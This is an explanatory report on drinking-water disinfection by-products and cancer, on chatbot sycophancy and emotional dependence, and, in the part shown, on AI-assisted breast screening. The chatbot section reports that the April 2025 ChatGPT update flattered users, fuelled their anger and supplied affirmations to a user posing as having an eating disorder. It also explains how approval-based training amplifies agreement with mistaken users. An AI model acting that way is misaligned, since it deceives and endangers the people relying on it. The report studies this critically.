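With a share of 80 percent, the goal would be 280 micrograms per liter, close to the 300 that EPA had proposed in 1998. Almost all of the reduction from 300 to 70 therefore came from the new assumption about other sources of chloroform, not from a change in EPA's view of the cancer risk.

The new goal changed nothing for utilities, because the legal limit for total THMs stayed at 80 micrograms per litre. The goals for bromoform and bromodichloromethane stayed at zero. The animal evidence on bromodichloromethane had become less clear. Rats and mice had developed tumours when researchers put it into their stomachs in corn oil. In two later experiments, researchers gave it to animals in their drinking water for about two years and found little or no evidence that it caused cancer.

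### Bladder cancer in people

Most of the human evidence comes from case-control studies. Researchers find people with bladder cancer and similar people without it, reconstruct where they lived and what water they used over several decades, and calculate an odds ratio. *Heterogeneity in the Relationship between Disinfection By-Products in Drinking Water and Cancer* (Benmarhnia, Delpla and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 19 studies published between 1981 and 2010. Fourteen covered bladder cancer, with odds ratios from 1.20 to 2.99, and four of those found no statistically significant association.

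Single studies of this kind are often too small to be conclusive, so Cristina Villanueva, an epidemiologist in Barcelona, and her colleagues combined them. According to EPA's summary, their 2003 analysis of six case–control studies and two cohorts found a moderate excess of bladder cancer among people who had drunk chlorinated water for a long time, and a larger one after more than 40 years. Their 2004 analysis used estimates of each person's THM exposure over 40 years, from six case–control studies. The risk rose with exposure among men, with a statistically significant excess above 50 micrograms per litre, but there was no association among women.

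The difference between the sexes is hard to explain. In one American study the odds ratio was 1.8 for men and 0.6 for women. Benmarhnia and colleagues mention possible biological reasons, including hormones, how often people empty their bladders, and an enzyme that processes chloroform and may be more active in men. They also mention confounding, where some other difference between the people compared produced the result. Nobody has tested these explanations well enough to choose among them.

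Villanueva's Spanish case–control study suggests that drinking may not be the main route of exposure. It found an odds ratio of 1.83 for high exposure through showers and baths, and 1.35 for high exposure through drinking, according to *Blood Trihalomethanes and Human Cancer* (Fu, Xue and colleagues, 2025). THMs evaporate easily from hot water and pass through the skin. The liver breaks down much of what a person swallows before it reaches the rest of the body, but chemicals absorbed through the skin or lungs don't pass through the liver first. In one experiment cited by Fu and colleagues, the blood concentration of bromodichloromethane was about 35 times as high after skin contact as after swallowing the same amount.

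*Total Fluid and Water Consumption* (Michaud, Kogevinas and colleagues, 2007) used the same Spanish research to examine how much people drank. *Drink a Toast to Tap Water* (Tibbetts, 2007) reports that people who drank more water had less bladder cancer, whatever the THM level. Frequent urination may flush carcinogens out of the bladder. If so, a study that multiplies THM level by water intake could mislead, because the people who drink the most water get both the largest dose and the most protection.

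A cohort study avoids some of these difficulties by recording people's exposure first and then tracking who falls ill. Helte, Säve-Söderbergh and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Chlorination by-products in drinking water and risk of bladder cancer* that case–control studies had consistently linked by-products to bladder cancer, but large cohort studies had not confirmed the link.

### From odds ratios to attributable cases

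"Attributable cases" are those that would not occur without the exposure. To estimate them, researchers group people by THM level, assign each group an odds ratio from the human studies, work out how many cancers there would have been without the exposure, and subtract that from the actual number.

Suppose a country has 70,000 bladder cancers a year and everyone drinks water that raises the risk by a factor of 1.11. Without the exposure there would be 70,000 ÷ 1.11, or about 63,000 cases. The other 7,000 are attributable to the water if it really causes the extra risk, an assumption this calculation cannot test.

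The main estimate for Europe comes from Evlampidou, Font-Ribera and colleagues (2020), in *Trihalomethanes in Drinking Water and Bladder Cancer Burden in the European Union*. They collected trihalomethane (THM) levels from routine monitoring and used pooled studies to estimate a linear relationship between THMs and bladder cancer. They attributed more than 6,500 bladder cancers a year to THMs, nearly 5 percent of all cases, according to Medical Xpress' *Exposure to chemicals in drinking water* (2020).

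Evans, Campbell and Naidenko (2020) reached a similar number for the United States in *Analysis of Cumulative Cancer Risk Associated with Disinfection Byproducts*. They calculated about 6,800 attributable bladder cancer cases a year, roughly a tenth of the American total. They used records from 48,363 water systems serving 279 million people, whose water contained an average of 26 micrograms of THMs per litre. Their odds ratios came from a 2015 paper by Regli and colleagues on bromide pollution in rivers, *Estimating Potential Increased Bladder Cancer Risk Due to Increased Bromide Concentrations*. Evans, Campbell and Naidenko all work for the Environmental Working Group, which campaigns for stricter limits.

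The estimates are very uncertain. Evans and colleagues put the extra lifetime risk at 3 in 1,000, with a range of 0.2 to 5.7 in 1,000. EPA's best estimates, which they cite, range from 731 to 6,720 cases a year, depending on the method. EPA's 1998 range was 1,100 to 9,300, so later research has not narrowed it much.

Someone who develops bladder cancer this year may have it because of water they drank in the 1970s, when THM levels in many cities were higher. Evans and colleagues accept that people drinking American water today may therefore face a lower risk than their calculation implies. The calculation also assumes that risk rises in a straight line from zero, so that a small dose given to many people causes as much cancer as a large dose given to a few. EPA abandoned that assumption for chloroform.

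### Reasons to doubt the link

Smoking is a major cause of bladder cancer, and a modest difference in smoking rates could produce an effect of this size. Suppose smokers have three times the risk of non-smokers. If 33 percent of people smoke in a town with chlorinated river water, against 25 percent in a town with clean groundwater, the first town will have about 11 percent more bladder cancer even if its water is harmless. Most of the studies adjust for smoking, which should remove most of that difference, but the adjustment is imperfect because people misreport how much they smoked. Industrial jobs and arsenic in the water also cause bladder cancer, and both vary from place to place.

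The studies also disagree about who is at risk. An American study from the 1970s, summarized by EPA, found the association in women and in non-smokers of both sexes. A later study in Iowa found it in men and in smokers, but not in women or non-smokers. In Maryland it appeared only in male smokers, while in Finland the risk was higher among non-smokers. The effect could differ between populations, but with results this contradictory, chance probably accounts for some of them.

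Exposure is hard to reconstruct because almost nobody measured THMs before 1974. Researchers have to estimate earlier levels from the source of the water and how the plant treated it. In a Colorado study, people who had drunk chlorinated surface water for longer had more bladder cancer, but the cancer was not associated with the measured THM level. That could mean that the measurements were poor, that some other by-product was responsible, or that people who drink surface water differ in ways the study missed.

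Researchers also have not identified which by-product might cause bladder cancer. Chloroform is usually the most abundant THM, and EPA no longer thinks small amounts of it cause cancer. By-products give rats and mice tumours mainly in the liver, not the bladder. An Australian study found no DNA damage in people's bladder cells that rose with their THM exposure. *Hunting for Aquatic Bladder Carcinogens* (Bond, 2022), a conference talk, counted 48 possible compounds in just three families of by-products, so there are many candidates.

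Some of these objections have good replies. Errors in estimating exposure usually make a real effect look smaller, so poor THM records are more likely to lead researchers to miss a risk than to find a false one. But this does not address confounding. Richardson and Plewa suggest in a 2020 article, *To regulate or not to regulate?*, that rodents may be the wrong animals for this test. Rats and mice do not hold their urine as people do, so a by-product may not stay in the bladder long enough to cause a tumour.

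Genetic studies provide stronger evidence against smoking as the explanation. Evans and colleagues cite research that found by-products raise the risk of bladder cancer more in people with particular variants of the enzymes that process them. Smokers are no more likely than non-smokers to have these variants, so smoking is unlikely to explain the difference. However, the pattern varies between populations, which makes this evidence less decisive.

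IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer agency, classes chloroform and bromodichloromethane as "possibly carcinogenic to humans". It considers the evidence on the other two THMs, and on chlorinated drinking water itself, inadequate to classify them. It assessed chlorinated water in 1991, before most of the better studies of people. IARC's categories grade the strength of the evidence, not how many cancers a substance causes.

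### Bowel cancer, kidney disease and pregnancy

The evidence on bowel cancer is more mixed. Helte, Säve-Söderbergh and colleagues (2023), in *Disinfection by-products in drinking water and risk of colorectal cancer*, followed 58,672 Swedish adults for an average of almost 17 years and compared people whose water contained THMs with people whose waterworks did not use chlorine. The results are hazard ratios, which compare the rates at which people in different groups fell ill:

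| Group | Cancer | Hazard ratio | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, under 15 µg/L | Colorectal | 1.23 | 1.03 to 1.47 |
| Men, 15 µg/L or more | Colorectal | 1.26 | 1.05 to 1.51 |
| Men, 15 µg/L or more | Right side of the colon only | 1.59 | 1.11 to 2.27 |
| Women, 15 µg/L or more | Colorectal | 0.97 | 0.77 to 1.23 |

The levels are far below the American and European limits, so the result for men is worrying if it is right. But the two groups of men had almost the same excess of colorectal cancer, even though one group's average exposure was more than twice the other's. The more exposed men also had such similar THM levels that most of them must have got their water from only a few waterworks. Any other difference between the towns those waterworks supplied and the unchlorinated towns could have affected the comparison.

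Other studies have conflicting results. A 2010 meta-analysis cited by Helte and colleagues (2023) found that exposure raised the odds of colon cancer by 27 percent and of rectal cancer by 30 percent, but it drew on a small number of studies with serious limitations. According to Benmarhnia and colleagues, *Colorectal Cancer and Long-Term Exposure to Trihalomethanes in Drinking Water* (Villanueva, Gracia-Lavedan and colleagues, 2016) found no overall association in Spain and Italy. An analysis of women in Iowa published in 1997 linked chloroform to colon cancer but not to rectal cancer. A later analysis of Iowa women, described in the National Cancer Institute's *Drinking water contaminants*, found more rectal cancer at higher trihalomethane levels but inconsistent evidence for colon cancer.

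Researchers have recently linked THMs to several other diseases. In *Community Water Trihalomethanes and Chronic Kidney Disease*, Medgyesi, Mohan and colleagues (2025) studied 89,320 women who had worked in California schools, of whom 6,242 developed moderate or severe kidney disease. Women in the top 5 percent for brominated THMs, at 30 micrograms per litre or more, had 1.43 times the rate of kidney disease of women in the lowest quarter (interval 1.23 to 1.66). For chloroform the ratio was 1.12 (0.99 to 1.26), with no clear trend. Older animal experiments also found the brominated compounds more harmful to kidneys, which makes the result more believable. However, judging by the regional averages, a large share of the most exposed women lived around San Diego. Medgyesi and colleagues allowed for differences between regions, but with so much overlap it is hard to separate the effects of the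 water completely from those of the place.

*Drinking Water Contaminant Exposures and Risk of Uterine Cancer* (2026) found that women whose water contained at least 16 micrograms of THMs per litre had 1.18 times the rate of uterine cancer of women whose water contained 1.2 or less (interval 1.02 to 1.38). Chloroform had the strongest association of the four THMs, the reverse of the kidney result. *Lifetime exposure to brominated trihalomethanes in drinking water and swimming pool attendance* (Donat-Vargas, Kogevinas and colleagues, 2023) linked the brominated compounds to a form of leukaemia. Researchers who test many diseases against several compounds should expect a few weak associations by chance, so each of these findings needs repeating before it is treated as strong evidence.

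Fu and colleagues combined seven studies that measured THMs directly, in blood. People with cancer averaged 47 picograms (trillionths of a gram) per millilitre, against 36 in the comparison group. But a recent shower or swim can change such a reading, while a tumour may take decades to develop, so the result shows little about what caused the cancers.

Effects on pregnancy should be easier to study because the relevant exposure lasts weeks or months. In 1998 a Californian study reported more miscarriages among women who took in large amounts of THMs early in pregnancy. A 2005 study in three American communities found a link between miscarriage and bromodichloromethane, but not total THMs. In the same study, women exposed to 80 micrograms of total THMs per litre late in pregnancy had twice the risk of an unusually small baby. EPA concluded in 2006 that this research suggested a possible hazard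 but did not show that by-products caused any of these outcomes.

### Fourteen cases a year or several thousand?

Estimates from animals and from people differ widely. Under EPA's old assumption for chloroform, 6 micrograms per litre carried a lifetime risk of one in a million, so 60 micrograms would carry ten times that risk. Among 100 million people, that would mean 1,000 cancers over 70 years, or about 14 a year.

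Comparing this with the human studies requires the same population and the same water, so the table applies each method to the 279 million people in the American analysis and spreads the cancers over 70 years. The first row treats the average of 26 micrograms of total THMs per litre as if it were all chloroform. The other rows use the central risk estimates of Evans and colleagues.

| Basis of the estimate | Lifetime risk per million people | Cases a year |
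|---|---|---|
| EPA's old figure for chloroform | 4 | 17 |
| Animal tests of THMs and nine haloacetic acids | 70 | 280 |
| The same, with extra weight for exposure in childhood | 290 | 1,160 |
| Human studies of bladder cancer | 1,700 | 6,800 |

The human estimate is about 400 times the first figure. If chloroform has a threshold, the first figure should be close to zero and the ratio is even less meaningful. Evans and colleagues describe a gap of about 40-fold between the human estimate and the basic animal one, rather than the table's 24-fold, because they counted cancers over a 95-year lifetime.

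Much of the difference between the first two rows comes from counting more chemicals. The brominated by-products are more potent than chloroform in animal tests. EPA put the one-in-a-million level at only 1 to 2 micrograms per litre for bromodichloromethane and about 0.7 to 2.3 for dichloroacetic acid, a haloacetic acid. Giving extra weight to childhood exposure, as California does, raises the estimate about another fourfold.

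That leaves a sixfold gap. The animal calculation covers only the water people drink, not what they absorb in the shower. It also leaves out hundreds of by-products that nobody has tested in animals. In Richardson and Plewa's summary of tests on hamster cells, by-products containing iodine are generally the most toxic, followed by those with bromine and, well behind, those with chlorine. Iodoacetic acid damages DNA more than any other by-product tested, and no American limit covers it. Several groups of by-products that contain nitrogen are also much more toxic than THMs. In the eight utilities that DiLoreto and colleagues sampled, unregulated compounds accounted for at least three-quarters of the estimated toxicity to cells. Nobody has shown that toxicity to cells is a good guide to cancer, but if it were, including such compounds would at least quadruple an estimate based on the regulated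 ones.

The human estimate may instead be too high because of confounding, chance, or the use of risks from an earlier period for today's water. The bottom of its range is 210 in a million, which falls inside the range for the third row (170 to 620), so statistical uncertainty alone could explain the gap. A true figure of several hundred to a few thousand American cases a year would fit both kinds of evidence reasonably well, but zero is still possible.

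### Are THMs a good surrogate?

EPA limits THMs and five haloacetic acids because it expects other by-products to fall with them. If chloroform is harmless at these levels, it is useful mainly as a marker for more harmful by-products, and the limit protects people only to the extent that those by-products fall with it.

The regulated by-products are a fairly good marker of cancer risk when a utility removes organic matter before disinfecting, but a poor one when it changes its disinfectant. According to Richardson and Plewa, switching to chloramine can cut the regulated by-products by as much as 90 percent, but the water may contain much more of the toxic iodine and nitrogen compounds. EPA's estimates of cancers avoided assumed that risk would fall in proportion to the measured by-products, but nobody knows whether it did at utilities that switched to chloramine.

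Bromide causes a similar problem, because the American limit does not cover most of the brominated haloacetic acids. Furst (2025), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Regulatory Indicators for Brominated Haloacetic Acids in Drinking Water*, used 63,427 samples from 4,924 water systems to test how well the limit identifies water high in these acids. She set the threshold for six brominated acids at roughly 25 to 28 micrograms per litre, a level exceeded about as rarely as the existing limit. A sample that exceeded the limit of 60 for the five regulated acids had only about a one in ten chance (interval 6 to 17 percent) of also exceeding that threshold.

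A limit on all nine acids, which Furst says people expect EPA to adopt, would do little better. No more than about a quarter of breaches would coincide with a high level of brominated acids. A limit on bromide in the source water performed about as badly. The obvious alternative is to limit the six brominated acids directly, but nobody has set a health-based level for the group, so Furst had to define a "high" level by how rare it was.

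Richardson and Plewa propose measuring all the organic bromine and iodine in the water, which would include compounds that chemists have not yet identified. They also suggest testing extracts of tap water on cells, then looking for the chemicals responsible in the most toxic samples. Both methods would sometimes flag harmless compounds, and a result in hamster cells cannot be converted into a number of human cancers. But EPA usually wants long animal experiments before it sets a limit, and fewer laboratories now run them. Waiting for such tests on each of more than 700 known by-products would leave most of them unregulated indefinitely.

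Utilities can act before that research is done. Richardson and Plewa favour removing precursors with activated carbon or membranes and then using less chlorine, which should reduce the risk whichever organic by-product causes it. However, carbon does not remove bromide, and they know of no cheap way to do so.

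## Chatbots: flattery and emotional dependence found after release

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its chatbot ChatGPT flatter people. Users noticed within days, and the company withdrew it. Other possible effects of chatbots are slower and much harder to see. Researchers are still studying whether months of use make people lonelier or emotionally dependent, and the best trial so far suggests an effect on loneliness too small for any single user to notice.

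### The April 2025 update

ChatGPT then ran mainly on a model called GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of the company's two accounts, explains how the company updates such a model. Engineers first train it on examples of good answers. They then score answers the model writes and train it further to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

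For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

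Researchers call the resulting behaviour "sycophancy", which means agreeing with or praising users when an honest answer would not. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, ChatGPT supplied them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

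Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. These users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases specifically measured sycophancy, and it released the update because the users' reactions were positive.

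The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same evidence as the training. OpenAI judges these tests by thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. A model that has learned to please people should do well on all three measures. The automated tests did not depend on users' approval, but they were not broad enough to catch sycophancy. Only some of the expert testers sensed that something was wrong, and OpenAI overruled them.

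The company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24 and finished on Friday. By Sunday it had seen enough problems to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. The programmer Willison (2025) wrote that several journalists had contacted him about the story by April 30.

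OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking one, even when its metrics looked good. It also said it might let volunteers try some updates early and would announce even subtle changes. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the changes to be fairly subtle. The promises are sensible, but outsiders cannot easily check whether the company overrules its testers again.

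### Why approval rewards agreement

People tend to approve of answers that are useful, and also of answers that agree with them. A model trained on approval learns both. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a model more sycophantic than it was before. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for this kind of training.) In the standard idealised model, training changes the probability of each answer like this:

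new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β measures how strongly training favours high-scoring answers. If answers that agree with a user's mistake tend to score higher than answers that correct it, training makes agreement more common.

A small bias in raters' preferences can make a model much more likely to agree with mistaken users. Suppose a model initially agrees with a mistaken user 30 percent of the time, and raters comparing an agreeing answer with a correcting one prefer the agreeing one 55 percent of the time. If all agreeing answers get one score and all correcting answers another, each unit of β, the strength of optimization, multiplies the odds of agreement by 55/45, or about 1.22. With the raters' preference unchanged, the model agrees 34 percent of the time at β = 1, 54 percent at β = 5, and 76 percent at β = 10.

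Shapira and colleagues often found such gaps in reward, and the gaps changed the models' behaviour in every set-up they tried. The effect nearly disappears when a model is already confident of the right answer regardless of the user's opinion. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from increasing. But to apply it, trainers have to know which users are wrong, which is feasible in arithmetic and much harder when someone asks whether they were right to shout at a colleague.

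Their analysis makes OpenAI's explanation plausible but doesn't prove it. They define sycophancy as endorsing a false belief, a narrower behavior than what happened in April, and OpenAI has not published data showing how much the thumbs-up signal contributed.

### Loneliness and dependence

Sycophancy is visible in a single conversation, but loneliness has many causes, so researchers have to compare groups to look for a chatbot's contribution. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 981 people agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Four of the paper's eleven authors worked at OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

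People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. Participants chose how long to talk, so this result, the trial's best known, did not come from the random assignment. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but someone who had a bad month could still have talked more because of it. The average participant spent only about five minutes a day with ChatGPT, and the heaviest user 28, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a companion chatbot for hours.

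The randomised comparisons gave more mixed results. For the same amount of use, people assigned to personal conversations were slightly lonelier than those who could discuss anything, but less dependent on the chatbot. People assigned to either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those assigned to text, though this advantage faded among heavy users. Over the four weeks, participants as a whole became slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with other people. Fang and colleagues could not attribute either change to ChatGPT because they had no group without a chatbot.

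Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, half for two weeks and half for one day. They used software that blocked more than thirty assistants. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations, about enough to move an average person from the 50th to the 46th percentile of loneliness. They also saw more people in person and felt better supported. Their mood, general well-being and time spent working did not measurably change.

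Most participants used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only 3 percent of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some participants reported asking friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked an AI. The most likely explanation for the effect is therefore that the chatbot had replaced small contacts with other people. If so, the effect could remain even if a company removed all flattery from its chatbot.

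The trial is good, but its result is fragile. Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own feelings, and the loneliness result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.03). Two weeks after the trial the difference had grown to 0.16, but by then about 34 percent of the one-day group had dropped out, compared with 24 percent of the two-week group. The people who left may have differed from those who stayed. The effect was larger among people who had held an account for longer, but was unrelated to how much time they spent with AI each day, which is somewhat at odds with Fang and colleagues' finding on heavy use.

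Companion apps, which simulate a friend or partner, raise a stronger version of the same concern. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. This association could arise because the apps reduced people's contact with others or because people who were already withdrawing turned to the apps.

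### More than a million people a week

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many users show signs of serious distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives shares of the people active in a given week. Zeff (2025), in *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, put the total at more than 800 million, which gives the numbers in the last column:

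| Sign in the user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People a week |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,200,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,200,000 |

The rows overlap, since one person can show several of these signs. The numbers are also sensitive to small errors. If OpenAI's detection system wrongly flagged 0.05 percent of users, that would be 400,000 people, a third of the suicide figure. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to find most of the real cases.

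Even a perfect count of users in distress would not show how many ChatGPT had harmed, because many of its 800 million users would be thinking of suicide in any week if chatbots did not exist. Suppose that 1.2 million users are suicidal this week. If 1.15 million would have been suicidal without ChatGPT, the chatbot added a net 50,000 cases, but if 1.25 million would have been, it prevented a net 50,000. OpenAI's figure would be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know what happened to similar people who did not use the chatbot or who used a different version.

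The attachment figure is closer to a measure of harm, because people can't become attached to ChatGPT without using it. But OpenAI counted only potential signs of attachment, and even strong attachment may do little harm to someone who also has friends.

OpenAI also estimated that an update to its newer model, GPT-5, cut the share of answers that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80 percent in these kinds of conversation. In deliberately difficult test conversations about suicide, 91 percent of answers met the standards, up from 77 percent. Clinicians who rated answers agreed with each other 71 to 77 percent of the time, so experts can disagree about whether an answer meets the standards. These tests measure what the chatbot writes, and OpenAI has given no figures on whether users recovered. Still, the company added emotional reliance to its standard tests for future models, after admitting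 in May that its release process lacked such a test.

### Support and relief

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or using an AI assistant built for tasks. People seemed to benefit mainly from feeling heard. The relief was temporary, although it also appeared in a week-long study.

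In another study, people who texted a randomly chosen human every day became less lonely than people who texted a chatbot. The comparison slightly favoured the human partners, because participants had met them briefly in person and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. In a six-week study, college students who received an app designed to support well-being improved in emotional and general well-being compared with students who did not receive it. Part of that improvement could have come from being given something to try. The app also had a narrower purpose than ChatGPT, so its results are weak evidence about a general assistant.

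These benefits are compatible with Zhao and colleagues' result. A conversation can relieve loneliness for a night even if the habit leaves someone with fewer friends a year later. The effect depends largely on what the person would otherwise do. A student who talks to a chatbot at three in the morning may have nobody else awake, while someone who asks it for advice at lunch may be sitting beside a colleague who would gladly have helped. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026), a study of different types of companion users, cites evidence that companions can be very useful to isolated people, but that heavy, dependent use can worsen loneliness, particularly for those with little human support. Isolated people may therefore have the most to gain and the most to lose, and an average over all users would hide both effects.

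### What the courts have decided

By the end of 2025 there were at least ten known lawsuits against OpenAI and Character Technologies, which runs the companion app Character.AI, according to Psychiatric Times (2026). They concerned ten people, six adults and four minors, and seven of the ten had died by suicide. The first case against Character Technologies and Google was about 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III. In May 2025 the federal judge in that case, in Florida, refused to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that early stage. *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI* reports that she let claims of negligence and failure to warn proceed. The companies agreed to settle this and several other cases in January 2026, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings.

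The main rulings of 2026 concerned procedure. In February a California court brought together twelve cases against OpenAI. The plaintiffs claim that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about harming themselves (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). In April a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to halt a separate suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions. OpenAI had argued that the federal court should defer to related proceedings in state court. According to Daily Journal, Seeborg replied that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the company knew about, and that what it knew may differ between suicide and violence against others.

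None of these rulings decided whether a chatbot caused a death. AEI reports that OpenAI's defence in the Adam Raine case is that ChatGPT told him more than 100 times to contact people he trusted or a crisis service. Both sides could be right about what the transcripts contain, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and do harm in the next. OpenAI has said that it is strengthening its safeguards so that they remain reliable in long conversations. A trial would let a jury read a whole conversation, which is better evidence about one person than a company's average test score, but poor evidence about how often such harm occurs.

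On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Many of their accusations resemble those that states had recently settled with the social media company Meta, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

### When the companion changes

A company that finds a fault in a chatbot can replace the chatbot for everyone within a day, as OpenAI did in April 2025, but users attached to the old version may feel the repair as a loss. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users objected, some of them grieving for what they described as a friend, and the company responded within days by restoring the old model to paying customers. The warmth these users missed was probably related to the agreeableness that critics wanted OpenAI to reduce.

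*Disrupted Companionship* (2026) treats such changes as a risk in themselves and proposes a way to assess it. That seems right for companion apps, whose owners encourage attachment and can then alter or close the service at will. But the risk of upsetting users is a weak reason to keep a harmful model running, since more people would become attached to it in the meantime. A company could instead tell users in advance what will change and phase the old version out. If a model is endangering people, the company would have to act faster and accept that some users will be upset.

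### Laws on companion chatbots

California has gone furthest in regulating these products. Its *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which took effect on January 1, 2026, defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The definition probably covers some general assistants as well as apps sold as companions. Operators must tell users they are talking to a machine if users might reasonably think otherwise. They must also have a published procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide and for referring users to crisis services. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

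From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. Like OpenAI's weekly figures, these numbers will be hard to interpret, because a rise could mean more distressed users, better detection or a more cautious company.

For users known to be minors, SB 243 also requires a reminder every three hours to take a break. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2025 because he feared it would in effect ban minors from using the technology. On September 10, 2026, he signed a compromise, SB 1119, or "Adam's Law", which replaces the earlier rules for minors. Most of the new duties begin on July 1, 2027 (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). The old rules appear to lapse on January 1, 2027, which would leave a six-month gap.

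*SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires operators that admit children to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from praising children excessively, encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support, expressing romantic interest in them or discouraging them from taking breaks. By default, a child may use the chatbot for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day, with notifications and lasting memory of earlier conversations turned off. Only a parent can change these settings. Operators must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, and submit to independent audits.

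These rules will have side effects too. An operator must either determine each user's age, which may involve a face scan or an identity document, or apply the children's protections to everyone. Some companies will find it simpler to exclude minors, and a teenager might then turn to a less careful service. A time limit could also end a conversation at a bad moment, although the law separately requires referral to a crisis service. In one survey of 1,060 teenagers, 12 percent used AI companions for emotional or mental-health support. The ban on encouraging reliance might protect many of them, but an overly cautious company could make its chatbot refuse to discuss feelings.

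Colorado also passed a chatbot law in 2026, which requires operators of any publicly available conversational AI to estimate users' ages. Under draft regulations, operators could use largely the same methods to comply in both states.

It is unclear whether California's new law would have stopped the April 2025 update. The law requires a risk assessment for an update that "materially changes" a chatbot's functionality or performance, and OpenAI had expected this update to be fairly subtle. The assessment covers harm to children, but most of the people who complained about the flattery were probably adults.

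## AI in the clinic: better detection now, weaker skills later

Hospitals record what their doctors find, so researchers can measure how well the same doctor works with and without an AI tool. That makes a slow side effect easier to look for in medicine than among chatbot users. In breast screening and colonoscopy, AI usually helps doctors find more cancers or precancerous growths. The evidence that doctors later do worse without it comes mainly from one Polish study, and a Norwegian trial published in 2026 found no lasting loss.

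### Breast screening in Sweden

Two radiologists normally read every Swedish mammogram. In the MASAI trial, AI software marked suspicious areas and scored each mammogram for risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this system or to standard reading in 2021 and 2022. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent.

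Radiologists screening mammograms found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) then counted the "interval cancers", which screening had missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the group without AI. Screening therefore caught 338 of 420 known cancers (80.5 percent) with AI and 262 of 355 (73.8 percent) without it. The share of healthy women called back for more tests was the same in both groups.

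The fall in interval cancers could be due to chance. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95 percent interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The trial aimed to show that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20 percent, and the upper limit of 1.18 only just meets that test. AI also found 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat, but some might never have made the woman ill. Even so, radiologists using AI missed no more cancers while doing little more than half the reading, which is a considerable benefit where radiologists are scarce.

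A Spanish programme went further and left about two thirds of mammograms to the software alone. According to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, the detection rate rose by 15 percent, but the share of women called back rose by nearly as much. Radiologists who read fewer mammograms get less practice, which would matter if the software failed.

### Clinics in Kenya

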